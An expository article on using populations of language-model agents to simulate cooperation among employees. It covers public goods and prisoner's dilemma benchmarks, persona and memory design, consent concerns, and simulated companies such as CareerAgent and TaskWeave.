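# Simulating cooperation among employees with populations of language-model agents

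## Simulated workforces and the human behaviour they are meant to reproduce

A simulated workforce is a group of computer-run characters that represent the employees of an organisation. Each character has a job, colleagues and a set of possible actions, such as helping with a colleague's task or leaving the work to someone else. A program records what they all do under the same rules over many simulated days. Social scientists first built such populations with simple formulas for behaviour. More recently, they have begun to simulate employees with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the simulated staff cooperate, or decline to, roughly as real staff would, a manager or researcher can test a change in the simulation before imposing it on real employees.

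One reason to simulate a workforce is that a real employee can work under only one policy at a time. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, give the example of a company weighing three ways to introduce an AI tool. The company must choose one and wait months for results, and it never learns how the other two would have worked with the same people. A firm can randomly assign different policies to different teams, but such trials are expensive, and the firms willing to run them tend to be large. A simulated workforce can go through all three rollouts in parallel from the same starting point. Vaid and Whillans propose using these simulations before a real pilot, which would still be the final test. Even this use depends on the simulated employees behaving enough like the real ones.

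### Language models, agents and agent-based models

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It continues a passage one piece at a time. In *Beyond Static Responses*, Haase and Pokutta (2025) arrange the uses of such models in social science on six levels. At the lowest level, the model is a tool that might summarise a single email and retain nothing afterwards. It becomes an agent when it has memory, goals and an environment to act on. At the highest level, many agents influence one another, so shared norms can form among them.

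In a simulated workforce, an LLM agent is a large language model prompted to play one employee. Each round, the simulation program sends the model a description of the employee (the persona), a record of what has happened so far and the available choices. The program then extracts the choice from the model's reply, calculates the consequences for everyone and adds them to the record for the next round. The same model can play every employee, with only the text it receives changing from one to the next.

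Agent-based models, which predate language models, are simulations in which group outcomes arise from the choices of many separate agents. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) lists their parts as the agents, the environment they act in and the interactions between them. Traditionally the agents follow fixed rules, for example "help today if at least half of your colleagues helped yesterday". A simulated workforce of LLM agents is an agent-based model in which a language model generates the agents' choices in place of these rules.

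Two related kinds of research use similar methods for other purposes. Some researchers put LLM agents into games of cooperation to learn how AI systems themselves behave, since these systems may soon deal with one another on people's behalf. Others want agents that can do office work. *AutoBuddy* (2026) includes a generator that creates a fictional organisation, with employment histories, mail, chat, calendars and files, and it scores an AI agent on tasks carried out in one employee's workspace. The fictional colleagues make the tasks realistic, but the evaluation does not measure whether they behave like people. These different aims affect how results are judged. If LLM agents share more generously than humans do, that is an error in a simulation of human employees, but a finding, and perhaps a welcome one, in research on AI behaviour. For a firm that only wants office work done, the generosity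 matters only if it improves the work.

### Two games of cooperation

Colleagues often face social dilemmas, in which each person gains by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. Experimenters study these dilemmas with simplified games that have exact payoffs, and simulations of employees use both the games and the results from human players.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *An Agent-Based Model of Cooperation and Competition in Organizational Systems* (Fonte and Monteiro, 2026) applies these payoffs to the office, where an employee who takes the credit for a cooperative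 colleague's effort gets 5 and the colleague gets 0.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Take four employees with 20 spare hours each. An hour that an employee keeps is worth 1 to that employee alone. An hour spent on a shared project, say a manual that the whole team will use, is worth 0.4 to every member of the team, including the one who did the work. For each employee,

own payoff = endowment − own contribution + r × total contributions,

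where the endowment is 20 and r is 0.4.

| What the team does | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 hours | 20 − 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 20 − 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 20 − 0 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 | 116 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

The employee with 44 is free-riding, which means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. An employee who gives an hour gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so a purely selfish employee keeps everything. But the team as a whole gets 1.6 from that hour. The dilemma exists whenever r (here 0.4) is below 1 and r multiplied by the number of players is above 1.

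### How people play

In public goods experiments, people contribute at first, although contributions would be zero in every round if everyone were selfish and expected the same of others. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a working paper that became an *American Economic Review* article in 2000, cite a survey of 12 experiments in which contributions in the first rounds averaged between 40 and 60 percent of the endowment. Cooperation then declined, and in the final round 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing and many of the rest gave close to nothing.

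A good part of the explanation is conditional cooperation, the habit of contributing more when others have contributed more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured it directly in the four-player game with 20 tokens and r = 0.4. They asked 44 students to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20. So that the answers affected earnings, they drew one member of each group at random and paid out according to that member's table. The students played only once, so no one could gain by building a reputation.

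Half of the students were conditional cooperators. About 30 percent chose to give nothing, whatever the others gave. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to about half the endowment, then gave less as the others gave more. Three students fitted none of these patterns. All 44 also made a contribution without knowing what the others would give, and these averaged 6.7 tokens, a third of the endowment. That is slightly below the usual range for opening rounds, so "near half" is a rough benchmark.

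Most conditional cooperators also gave somewhat less than the others' average, which is enough to produce the decline. In an invented example, three people each give 80 percent of what the other members gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth never gives. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give about 5.3 in the next round and 2.8 in the one after, though none of them has become more selfish. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively offer the same mechanism as the reason contributions keep falling in repeated games.

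The decline is less steady outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas followed more than 7,000 borrowers in Sierra Leone who had to make monthly loan repayments jointly or lose access to credit as a group. These borrowers had far more at stake than students playing with tokens. According to William & Mary's announcement, *New study shows how — and why — cooperation declines over time*, cooperation started high and eroded, recovered sharply when a new loan cycle began and the lender reminded everyone of the consequences, then eroded faster than before. The researchers attribute this mainly to fading motivation, and less to calculation or learning how the game works. A simulated team whose contributions fall smoothly to zero would therefore match the laboratory results but fail to reproduce the rebounds seen among borrowers.

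The decline also depends on what people can do about free-riders. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, each player saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce their earnings. Each penalty point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Since punishing brings the punisher no money, selfish players should never do it, and the option should not affect how much anyone gives.

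When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, allowing punishment raised average contributions from 3.7 to 11.5 of a possible 20 tokens. In groups that stayed together, the average rose from 7.5 to 17.0, and 82.5 percent of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment. In one of these groups, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and all 20 tokens in the last round with it. Players mostly punished people who gave less than the group average, and the penalties were heavier the further below it they fell. Only the stable groups settled on full contribution as a standard, while contributions in the reshuffled groups stayed scattered over the whole range. Most employees are closer to the stable case, although they know one another and the students in the experiment did not.

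A simulated group can therefore be compared with human groups on four patterns: first contributions near half the endowment, a decline over rounds, conditional cooperation by many but not all members, and a marked rise in contributions when members can pay to punish each other. These patterns come largely from anonymous students playing for modest sums under neutral wording. The instructions used terms such as "project" and "assigning points" and did not mention punishment. Matching the patterns is therefore much stronger evidence that a simulation reproduces behaviour in the game than that it reproduces behaviour in an office.

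### Rule-based models of employees

Before language models could simulate employees, researchers modelled cooperation at work with agents that followed fixed rules. In *The Effects of Incentives, Social Norms, and Employees’ Values on Work Performance*, Roos, Reale and Banning (2021) simulated a company of 100 employees who divide a ten-hour day between their own tasks, helping colleagues and shirking. An employee's output is the square root of the product of the hours they spend on their own tasks and the average hours their colleagues spend helping. Output is highest, at 5 units per employee, when everyone spends five hours on their own tasks and five hours helping. If everyone shirks for two hours and splits the other eight evenly, output is 4 units per employee, or 80 percent of the optimum.

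How much an employee helps or shirks depends on a social norm. Each day's norm is weighted 90% to the previous day's norm and 10% to what employees did that day. Employees then deviate from the norm at random, by amounts that depend on their values. The workforce is divided equally into four groups according to what they value most: security and conformity, self-direction, power and achievement, or the welfare of others. Self-directed employees shirk less than the norm under trusting management and more under controlling management. Employees who value security react the opposite way, but stray less from the norm. Individual bonuses make achievement-minded employees help much less, a rule based partly on a field experiment with bicycle messengers.

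After 500 simulated days with a flat wage, the company reached 87 percent of its best possible output under trusting management and 22 percent under controlling management. Roos, Reale and Banning ran a revised version for 3,000 days in *A value-based model of job performance* (2022), and output reached 94 percent under trusting management and fell to zero under controlling management. A neutral management style gave 67 percent. Adding group bonuses raised this to 74 percent, while individual bonuses eventually reduced it to about zero. The researchers call a fall to zero highly unrealistic, because real managers would step in long before then.

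The model is useful because anyone can trace why it behaves as it does. Under controlling management, the self-directed quarter of the staff shirks a little more, which shifts the norm, and the other three quarters gradually follow. When Roos and colleagues noticed that helping and shirking both declined slowly even under neutral management, they suspected that the large day-to-day swings of the self-directed employees were the cause. They reduced that one parameter and the decline disappeared. However, the model is not evidence that controlling managers ruin real companies, because the researchers wrote the reaction to control into the rules. The simulation calculates how far that reaction spreads.

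Researchers at Copenhagen Business School gave simulated employees three motives: self-interest, a conditional willingness to help and an unconditional one. Employees could switch between them as incentives and colleagues' behaviour changed. Cooperation broke down when helpful employees overexerted themselves to make up for self-interested ones, a danger the public goods game cannot capture because its players never tire. Unconditional helpers in central positions spread cooperation in open networks, where people's tasks differ, but mostly compensated for free-riding in closed networks, where tasks are similar. Strong incentives reduced the need to give these helpers several cooperative tasks.

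The approach is still in use. Fonte and Monteiro had 40,000 agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their four nearest contacts. Some agents cooperate with a fixed probability. The others are adaptive, and cooperate less as they accumulate gains and more as their reputation falls. An agent loses a point of reputation each time it defects, and one that runs out of points is dismissed and replaced by an agent of random type. In one run that began with equal numbers of both types, the fixed cooperators grew to 64 percent of the workforce and had average gains of 163, compared with 109 for the adaptive agents. The formulas largely explain this result. An adaptive agent is never more likely to cooperate than a fixed one, so it tends to lose reputation sooner, and the replacement for a dismissed agent starts with no gains.

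### What a language model changes

A fixed rule covers only the situations its author thought of. The employees in the model of values and pay cannot respond to an apology, a rumour or a badly worded memo, because none of these is a variable. An LLM agent can read all of these as text and argue, promise or complain in return. Gao and colleagues stress that such agents react to their surroundings without explicit instructions for each case, whereas a rule-based agent designed for one environment may be useless in another. A researcher who wants to test a policy can describe it in ordinary language. Vaid and Whillans's scheme introduces a new AI tool as a change in the agents' working days, with only some employees getting access, and the researcher does not have to decide in advance how each employee will react.

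The drawback is that causes are hard to identify. A language model has billions of parameters, and none of them is labelled "need for autonomy". If a team of LLM agents stops cooperating in the fourth week, a researcher has no single number to lower to see whether cooperation resumes. The researcher can rewrite a sentence in the persona and run the simulation again, but the new sentence may alter several things at once. Vaid and Whillans point out that managers could also interview the simulated staff about their reasons. The answers might well suggest hypotheses, but they are more text from the same model, and an agent's account of why it stopped helping need not describe what produced the choice.

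Human benchmarks matter more for LLM agents than they did for the older rule-based models. Researchers who write a rule-based model know whether it includes conditional cooperation, but nobody writes that rule for a language model. They can find out whether LLM agents cooperate conditionally only by letting them play and comparing their choices with people's.

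## Simulated employees: personas, motives and memory

To simulate an employee, a researcher must first choose a language model and decide what to put in the persona, where that information comes from, what the agent remembers, whether it reasons before acting, how random its choices are and what form those choices take. Many researchers also give the agent a motive. All these decisions involve assumptions about people, which are easy to miss because most of the decisions look like technical settings.

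### The model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. The result is a base model, which continues any passage plausibly. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and gives correct, helpful answers. Most simulations use post-trained models because they are easier to obtain and prompt. This choice assumes that a model trained to be helpful can still play an employee who is tired, resentful or wrong.

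Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested that assumption on transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability each model gave to the answers people had chosen. Post-trained models did worse than their own base models in almost every comparison. The average gaps were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. A newer assistant is therefore not necessarily a better stand-in for an employee. Post-training on human behaviour can help, though. Centaur, a model tuned on the results of earlier experiments, predicted people's answers better than its base model did on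 tasks outside its training data.

### What goes into the persona

The simplest persona lists a few facts such as age, gender, education and job. Researchers who use it assume that people who share these facts behave much alike. When Binz and colleagues added such facts to the start of each transcript, along with questionnaire results when available, predictions of individual answers hardly changed.

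Richer descriptions make simulations of people more accurate on some measures. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) simulated 1,052 American adults, each from different parts of a record that included a two-hour interview, surveys and economic games played for real money. With demographic facts alone, the simulations reproduced 60.4 percent of a person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, compared with 59.3 percent for always picking the most common answer. Interviews and surveys combined raised the figure to 72.8 percent, not far below the 79.5 percent of answers that people themselves repeated two weeks later.

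Adding interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the games, which included a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices. The two-hour life-story interviews made the simulations better at predicting what people believe but not whether they share money, which a simulation of cooperation needs to predict.

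A persona that works with one model may also need retesting on the next. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that further training can make a model respond more strongly to personas in general but less strongly to a particular characteristic.

### Replicas built from company data

An employer has information that a survey researcher lacks, and Vaid and Whillans set out how a simulation could use it. They draw on three sources:

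- Human resources records supply each person's role, team and manager.
- Psychometric questionnaires, which are standardised tests of attitudes and traits, measure work engagement, trust in the team, creativity and psychological safety (the confidence that one can speak up or admit a mistake without suffering for it).
- Organisation-wide surveys describe the company's climate and culture and the norms of its teams.

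The replica of an employee has two layers. A demographic prompt steers the model towards the patterns it has learned for people with that role and background, and the employee's own questionnaire scores then move the replica away from those patterns. For example, if a payroll accountant trusts her team far more than most accountants do, the demographic layer alone would give her replica an accountant's typical trust, and the individual layer should correct it. The design assumes that the scores capture what drives an employee's behaviour and that the model gives them more weight than the stereotype.

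The agent also needs a working day to respond to, and the day's events can be observed or generated. Observed events come from tools such as Microsoft Teams, so a morning of back-to-back meetings in the real calendar becomes part of the agent's morning. For generated events, a language model writes the meetings, changes in workload and exchanges with colleagues. Observed events really happened, but collecting them is intrusive and they cover only past days. Generated events avoid both problems, but the simulated office may have the kinds of conflict that language models tend to write about rather than those the real company has. Vaid and Whillans also suggest placing agents in teams that mirror the real ones, with more contact within teams than between them. Their article describes this design but reports no results from it.

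### Consent and who is missing

Data of this kind could easily hurt the people who supply it. Vaid and Whillans want employees to consent when they enrol, again whenever the company uses the simulation for a substantially new purpose, and periodically after that, because people change. The company should not use data it gathered to plan an AI rollout as evidence about someone's performance. Vaid and Whillans want the system itself to keep its outputs out of performance reviews and disciplinary decisions, since a written policy is easier to ignore. They also ask for a log of every query, a contractual ban on merging the data with other records, and outside audits. They reason that testing a policy on replicas of real employees falls somewhere between modelling the employees and experimenting on them, and that it is prudent to treat it as closer to an experiment.

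Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the team behind the 1,052 simulated Americans has an audit log that lets the people represented see what their agents are doing. Vaid and Whillans do not ask for this access, but they do want employees facing a restructuring to see its predicted effects, grouped by role and team.

Consent also creates a statistical problem, because employees who agree to take part may be more open to new experiences, more secure in their jobs or more trusting of management. A policy designed around their replicas could work badly for everyone else, so Vaid and Whillans would require developers to show that the results hold beyond the participants and to disclose whom the simulation does not cover. This bias is a particular problem for research on cooperation, where willingness to trust the employer is one of the things under study. A simulated workforce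 made only of volunteers could look more trusting than the real one from the start.

### Memory, reasoning and the form of the answer

An agent's memory consists only of what the program puts into its prompt. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the prompt summarises the neighbours' choices and the payoffs from the previous round, and the agent answers "cooperate" or "defect". Because the prompt covers only that round, the agent cannot punish a neighbour for defecting in an earlier one.

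Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters living in a small virtual town, is at the other extreme. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a program that stores each agent's experiences as text, retrieves the relevant ones, condenses them into broader reflections and uses all of this to plan. A simulated employee might record three unanswered requests for help, conclude that a colleague is unreliable and plan the week without him. This design assumes that the model generalises from episodes roughly as people do. According to work cited in *The Energy Society*, simple logs of past actions are enough for simpler settings. Ten rounds of a public goods game fit easily in a log, but a year at the office may not. If it doesn't, whoever writes the retrieval rule determines which favours and slights an agent remembers.

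Researchers can also ask for an immediate choice or tell the agent to think first, and this setting can reverse the result. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single public goods game in a group of four and cooperated in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Cooperation fell sharply when it had to reason in steps, and asking it to reconsider its decision cut the likelihood of cooperating by 57.7 percent. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that models built to reason free-rode much more than conventional ones, which hardly did so at all. By choosing a setting, researchers in effect assume either that employees help out of habit or that they work out what they would lose by helping.

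*What People Almost Did* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent's written reasons for a choice reflect the model's own computation from whether they match the reasoning of the people the agent represents. The match with people can be poor. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's stated reasons to predict their reactions to product ideas, then substituted reasons written by a model, and the predictions often got worse. A common fault was repeating the product's selling points on behalf of someone who had rejected them. A simulated employee who has just read a memo about a new bonus scheme could repeat the memo's arguments in the same way.

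Another setting, temperature, controls randomness. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word and draws one, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. Running one persona a hundred times at a high temperature gives a hundred draws from one description, not a hundred different colleagues. More randomness also doesn't make an assistant human-like. Binz and colleagues found that the most probable answers of post-trained models matched people's less often than those of base models did, and concluded that post-trained models were not merely too predictable.

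Finally, the agent has to answer in a form that the program can use, such as a choice between two options, a number of hours or free text. A choice between helping and refusing excludes conditional answers such as "yes, but on Thursday". Some answers will be unusable. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 various roles in economic games and left out any game in which it refused to play or made no valid choice. Their counts imply that they excluded about 4 percent of the prisoner's dilemma games for agents in cooperative roles and about 14 percent for those in competitive roles. Researchers who drop unusable answers assume that the missing agents would have behaved like the rest, and such uneven losses make that doubtful.

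### Motives in one sentence

The simplest way to give an agent a motive is to state it. Phelps and Russell's experiment is a clear example, although its models date from 2023 and are long obsolete. Phelps and Russell wrote three short character descriptions for each of five groups. None of the descriptions mentioned payoffs, so the same characters could play any game. Random variations in layout and labels brought the total to 450 agents.

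Each agent played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed partners. One partner always cooperated and another always defected. Two more copied the agent's previous move, but one opened by cooperating and the other by defecting. The agents also played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say.

| Group | Example of a character | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
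|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | selfless philanthropist | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | helpful individual who values teamwork | 62% | 38% |
| Control | helpful assistant | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | cunning strategist | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | ruthless equities trader | 34% | 3% |

The order is what one would expect from the descriptions. The control agents, which had no motive, behaved much like the cooperative ones in the prisoner's dilemma, so leaving the motive out does not produce a neutral employee.

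The failed predictions concerned finer points of strategy. Phelps and Russell expected selfish agents to cooperate very little whatever their partner did, but in two of the three model versions these agents cooperated more with cooperative partners, which looks more like reciprocity than selfishness. They also expected cooperative agents to treat a partner who could be persuaded to cooperate better than one who always defected, but found no significant difference.

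### Motives taken from past behaviour

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, base each profile on a record of what a person did instead of inventing a character. Their main example used 366 public goods games that people had played under many different rules, some with chat, rewards or punishment. A language model read the records of 3,691 players and scored each player from 0 to 10 on up to 30 features drawn from the research literature, such as willingness to punish. It could give a score only if the record contained direct evidence, which it had to cite. For example, a profile might give someone an 8 for withdrawing after others behave badly, and cite contributions of 20, 20 and 18, then 4 after two other players gave nothing.

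The researchers then gave these profiles to simulated players and looked for the features that made the simulated games most like the human ones. They fixed this choice of features, then tested it on 250 more games with new people and 40 new combinations of rules. They repeated the procedure for a bargaining game, in which three people trade chips of privately known value, and for a money-request game. In the classic money-request game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus.

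In the table, a score of 0 means the simulation did no better than an uninformed guess, and a score of 100 means it came as close to the human results as a second sample of people typically would.

| Information given to each simulated player | Public goods | Bargaining | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best of three general-purpose persona collections | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
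| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Best two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All available features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

For public goods games, the best single feature was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or cause conflict. The 65.5 figure is uncertain (95 percent interval 37.6 to 68.1), but this feature clearly did better than no profile. Adding more detail brought no clear benefit, and in bargaining the full profile did worse than one feature. Some plausible features made the simulation less like human behaviour than no profile did, such as a player's habit of making promises in public goods games.

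Two other results limit what an employer could do with such profiles. When Na and colleagues gave simulated players in a public goods game the profile from the money-request game, the score fell to −68.0, far below guessing. The money-request scores also pool results from many payoff rules, and when the researchers compared each simulated choice with what people did under the same rule, agents without profiles did better than agents with them. A manager who wants to know how staff will respond to one specific change needs accuracy under individual rules.

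### The circularity problem

If a researcher tells an agent that it values teamwork and the agent then cooperates, the agent has followed an instruction. The result does not show that people cooperate because they value teamwork, or that they cooperate at all. Phelps and Russell acknowledge that their selfless philanthropist was likely to cooperate because the training text had supplied that expectation. They wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 could turn a described motive into moves in a game, and their design is sound for that question. But their table does not show that a company could raise cooperation from 56 to 67 percent by hiring altruists.

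Circular results are harder to spot when the prompt describes a trait with a number. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) built replicas of 25 chief executives from speeches, interviews and news articles. Software scored these texts on five moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, and all the replicas filled in a questionnaire about the same concerns. When the prompt included the scores and basic demographic facts, the questionnaire answers correlated with the scores at between 0.60 and 0.67 on four of the five concerns. But this mainly measures how well the model reproduces scores it was given. Replicas that received the executives' words without the scores showed little consistent agreement. Either the model could not find the moral profile in the texts, or the software's scores did not capture it.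 Garzon-Vico and colleagues also compared replicas of 181 executives with human participants in a study of moral dilemmas, a test that does not depend on reproducing the scores.

Researchers usually respond by seeding an agent with measured traits and then testing only behaviour they did not seed. Park and colleagues withheld the survey questions they tested and any others that overlapped with them. When they predicted an answer on a personality test, they also withheld every other answer about the same trait. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, apply the idea to 300 invented employees, whose personalities they draw from published population statistics. They supply each day's circumstances and let the model fill in that day's engagement, trust, creativity and psychological safety. Any link between a day's events and that day's trust is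 then, in their words, "emergent rather than seeded". This holds only for the daily links, because they calculated each employee's usual level of trust or engagement from personality, using published coefficients. A finding that conscientious agents are more engaged would therefore partly reflect those coefficients.

It is hard to separate the traits used to seed an agent from the behavior being tested, because personality questionnaires commonly include questions about how helpful and considerate people are. An agent seeded with high scores on these questions has more or less been indirectly told to cooperate. The model's training data may also include the published finding that the test is supposed to rediscover.

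Na and colleagues have a stronger defence, since their test used different people under different rules, and the human results appeared after the models' training data ended. They seeded a reaction to free-riders and tested how well whole groups did. But like the older rule-based models, their simulation cannot explain why people withdraw when others free-ride, because it starts from that reaction. The best feature to seed also depends on the language model. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulated players, the best feature became a person's general level of contribution, so Na and colleagues do not claim that their features are stable traits of the people described.

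A simulation that passes a clean test in one setting may also fail in another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that better prompts and similar repairs cannot rule out systematic error in a new setting. They recommend using such simulations to decide which ideas to test on people. Instructed motives are useful for that purpose. A researcher can ask what would happen to a team if a quarter of its members were selfish, as long as the answer is treated as conditional on that assumption.

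### Generous to the team, selfish towards head office

Suppose an employee gives 16 of her 20 spare hours to a manual for her own team one month, and 2 of 20 to a project for head office the next. Many workplaces have someone like her, but most of these methods struggle to represent her. An agent with a cooperative persona would be generous to both projects, and one with a selfish persona to neither. An agent with one overall generosity score might give 9 hours each time, which matches her average but is wrong in both months. A profile based on how she treats her teammates may not predict how she treats head office, since profiles can transfer poorly between games. A researcher could write her loyalties into the persona, but the reasoning would again be circular, because the agent would favor her team only because it was instructed to.

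Models can distinguish between relationships without instructions about motives. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-4 almost always cooperated when a prisoner's dilemma was presented as a chat between friends, and almost never when it was presented as a talk between teammates competing for promotion. But such an extreme shift would affect every agent in the simulated workforce alike, whereas employees may differ from one another.

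Company data are a better starting point. The questionnaires that Vaid and Whillans name cover trust in the team but not how an individual regards head office, and the survey of organisational climate describes the company as a whole. Researchers would therefore need a separate measure of trust in senior management. The agent's memory could then include relevant events from the employee's history, such as teammates covering for her during an illness and head office cancelling a bonus it had promised. The researcher would leave generosity out of the persona and withhold the employee's real responses to later requests from teammates and head office.

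If the agent reproduced the split, the researcher could change the history so that head office pays the bonus, and see how many hours the agent offers. To know whether that number is right, the researcher would need records of real employees whose head office paid the bonus.

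## Simulated organisations: incentives, hierarchy and communication

Personas and memories produce separate employees. To turn them into an organisation, a researcher adds rules about who works with whom, who assigns the work, what the firm pays for, what employees can see, whether they can talk to each other, who acts first and how much time passes between decisions. Program code enforces some of these rules the same way every time. The researcher leaves the rest to the language model, which may handle the same situation differently on another run.

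### A simulated week

An invented team of four, Maya, Tom, Ines and Raj, maintains a company's payroll software. On Monday the program creates four tasks that need 160 hours in total, which is all the time the team has in a 40-hour week. With no slack, every hour Raj spends on Ines's task delays his own. The program can assign the tasks by a fixed rota, an agent can assign them as manager (in some simulations the staff elect one), or the four can divide them among themselves. If they speak in turn and Maya goes first, she can take the easiest task, but if they all answer at once, two of them may pick the same task.

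On Tuesday Ines falls behind and asks Raj for help. To do this she needs a way to send messages, and the researcher decides whether Maya and Tom can read them. Raj promises to help her on Thursday afternoon. Unless the program enforces promises, he loses nothing by making this one and is free to break it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

In one example, a simulated employee, Raj, must divide eight hours between his own work and helping a colleague, Ines, and a formula calculates the results. An hour of his help benefits the team if it saves Ines two hours, but if it saves her only half an hour, Raj would be right to refuse, and a researcher would be wrong to count the refusal as selfish.

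The program pays everyone on Friday. If the bonus depends on each person's own task, Raj loses by helping. A bonus for the whole team may make helping benefit him, and a prize for the best of the four gives him a reason to let Ines fail. If Tom sees only a list of finished tasks, and Raj's is not on it, he will probably conclude that Raj is slow. If the list also showed hours spent helping, Raj would look generous. The simulation then jumps to the next Monday. Ines has about four chances a month to return the favour if decisions are weekly, and about twenty if they are daily.

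*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which used language models to simulate people in operations management, found them more reliable in roles that only had to respond to information about payoffs than in roles that had to interpret what other agents did or said, including cheap talk. Some models overreacted to a signal and others ignored it, and one badly played role could distort the information that everyone else relied on. A simulated manager has to interpret other agents in this way because it acts on their reports. The study recommends checking each role separately, because a simulation can reproduce the right overall result for the wrong reason.

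The program also needs a way to tell whether a task is finished, because the agents produce only text. In *The Energy Society*, where the agents represent AI systems rather than employees, the jobs are multiple-choice questions, so code can mark the answers. Office work rarely has an answer key. The two simulated companies described next solve the problem differently, and their methods heavily affect what their results mean.

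### CareerAgent, a company without fixed managers

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe an early simulated company, CareerAgent, in *Generative Organizational Behavior Simulation using Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*. The company follows holacracy, a management system that replaces permanent bosses with roles and self-governing teams called circles.

Each simulated week in CareerAgent begins with four tasks. A language model assigns members to them based on their skills, their current workload and a table of trust scores between pairs of members. Members of a circle can vote to change its membership, and a meeting then settles the roles. Each member plans which hours to spend on which task and with whom. The program merges overlapping plans, so that two agents who want to talk to each other meet once rather than twice. It then carries out the plans, and the model condenses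 what happened into memories. A task's completion score is the hours its members put in divided by the hours it required. Good scores raise the trust between members and poor ones lower it, so trust reflects whether colleagues put in their hours. The updated trust scores affect the next week's assignments.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues simulated 36 companies of 20 members for eight weeks each. The companies differed in the average and spread of their members' managerial and professional competence. More competent members completed more of their work, joined more circles and became more central in the network, and small communities formed around them. But companies with more competent staff completed less of their work overall. The researchers suggest that capable members took on too many tasks, so coordinating them took more effort.

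More competent companies also had much less stress, and competence explained 91 percent of the differences between companies. But the researchers had designed the agents so that the same workload raised stress by different amounts depending on competence, so this result largely reflects their own rule. The fall in completion is more interesting because the researchers did not program it directly. It is hard to interpret, however, because an expert's hour counts the same as a beginner's and quality does not count. The paper's introduction also gives the effect of average competence on completion as positive, while its regression table gives it as negative. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues offer guidance for managers, but they did not compare CareerAgent with any real company.

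### TaskWeave, a year in an IT company

TaskWeave includes a hierarchy, which CareerAgent lacks. Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used it in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* to simulate a year in a software company with 15 agents. A boss, managers and workers are spread across the technology, marketing and strategy departments. A fixed map of permitted links determines who may delegate to whom.

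Agents break the yearly plan into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. At each level they divide the plan into tasks, review what got done and revise the plan. The system gives each small task to a worker whose role fits it, along with any earlier results the task depends on. Finished work goes into a shared store that records who produced it and what they used. This is meant to prevent a common failure in long simulations, in which each document looks sensible but contradicts what the company decided months earlier. Simulating a full year cost $17.84 with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

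To measure completion, one language model turns each plan into a checklist, and two others judge from the company's documents whether each item was done. In the best run, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, workers completed 87 percent of weekly items on time and 99 percent eventually, compared with 82 and 93 percent of monthly items. With the weakest model that produced usable weekly plans, the figures were 58 and 68 percent. These figures are generous, because the judges are instructed to count an item as complete if its goal was "initiated or achieved", so an employee who wrote only the first paragraph of a report could pass.

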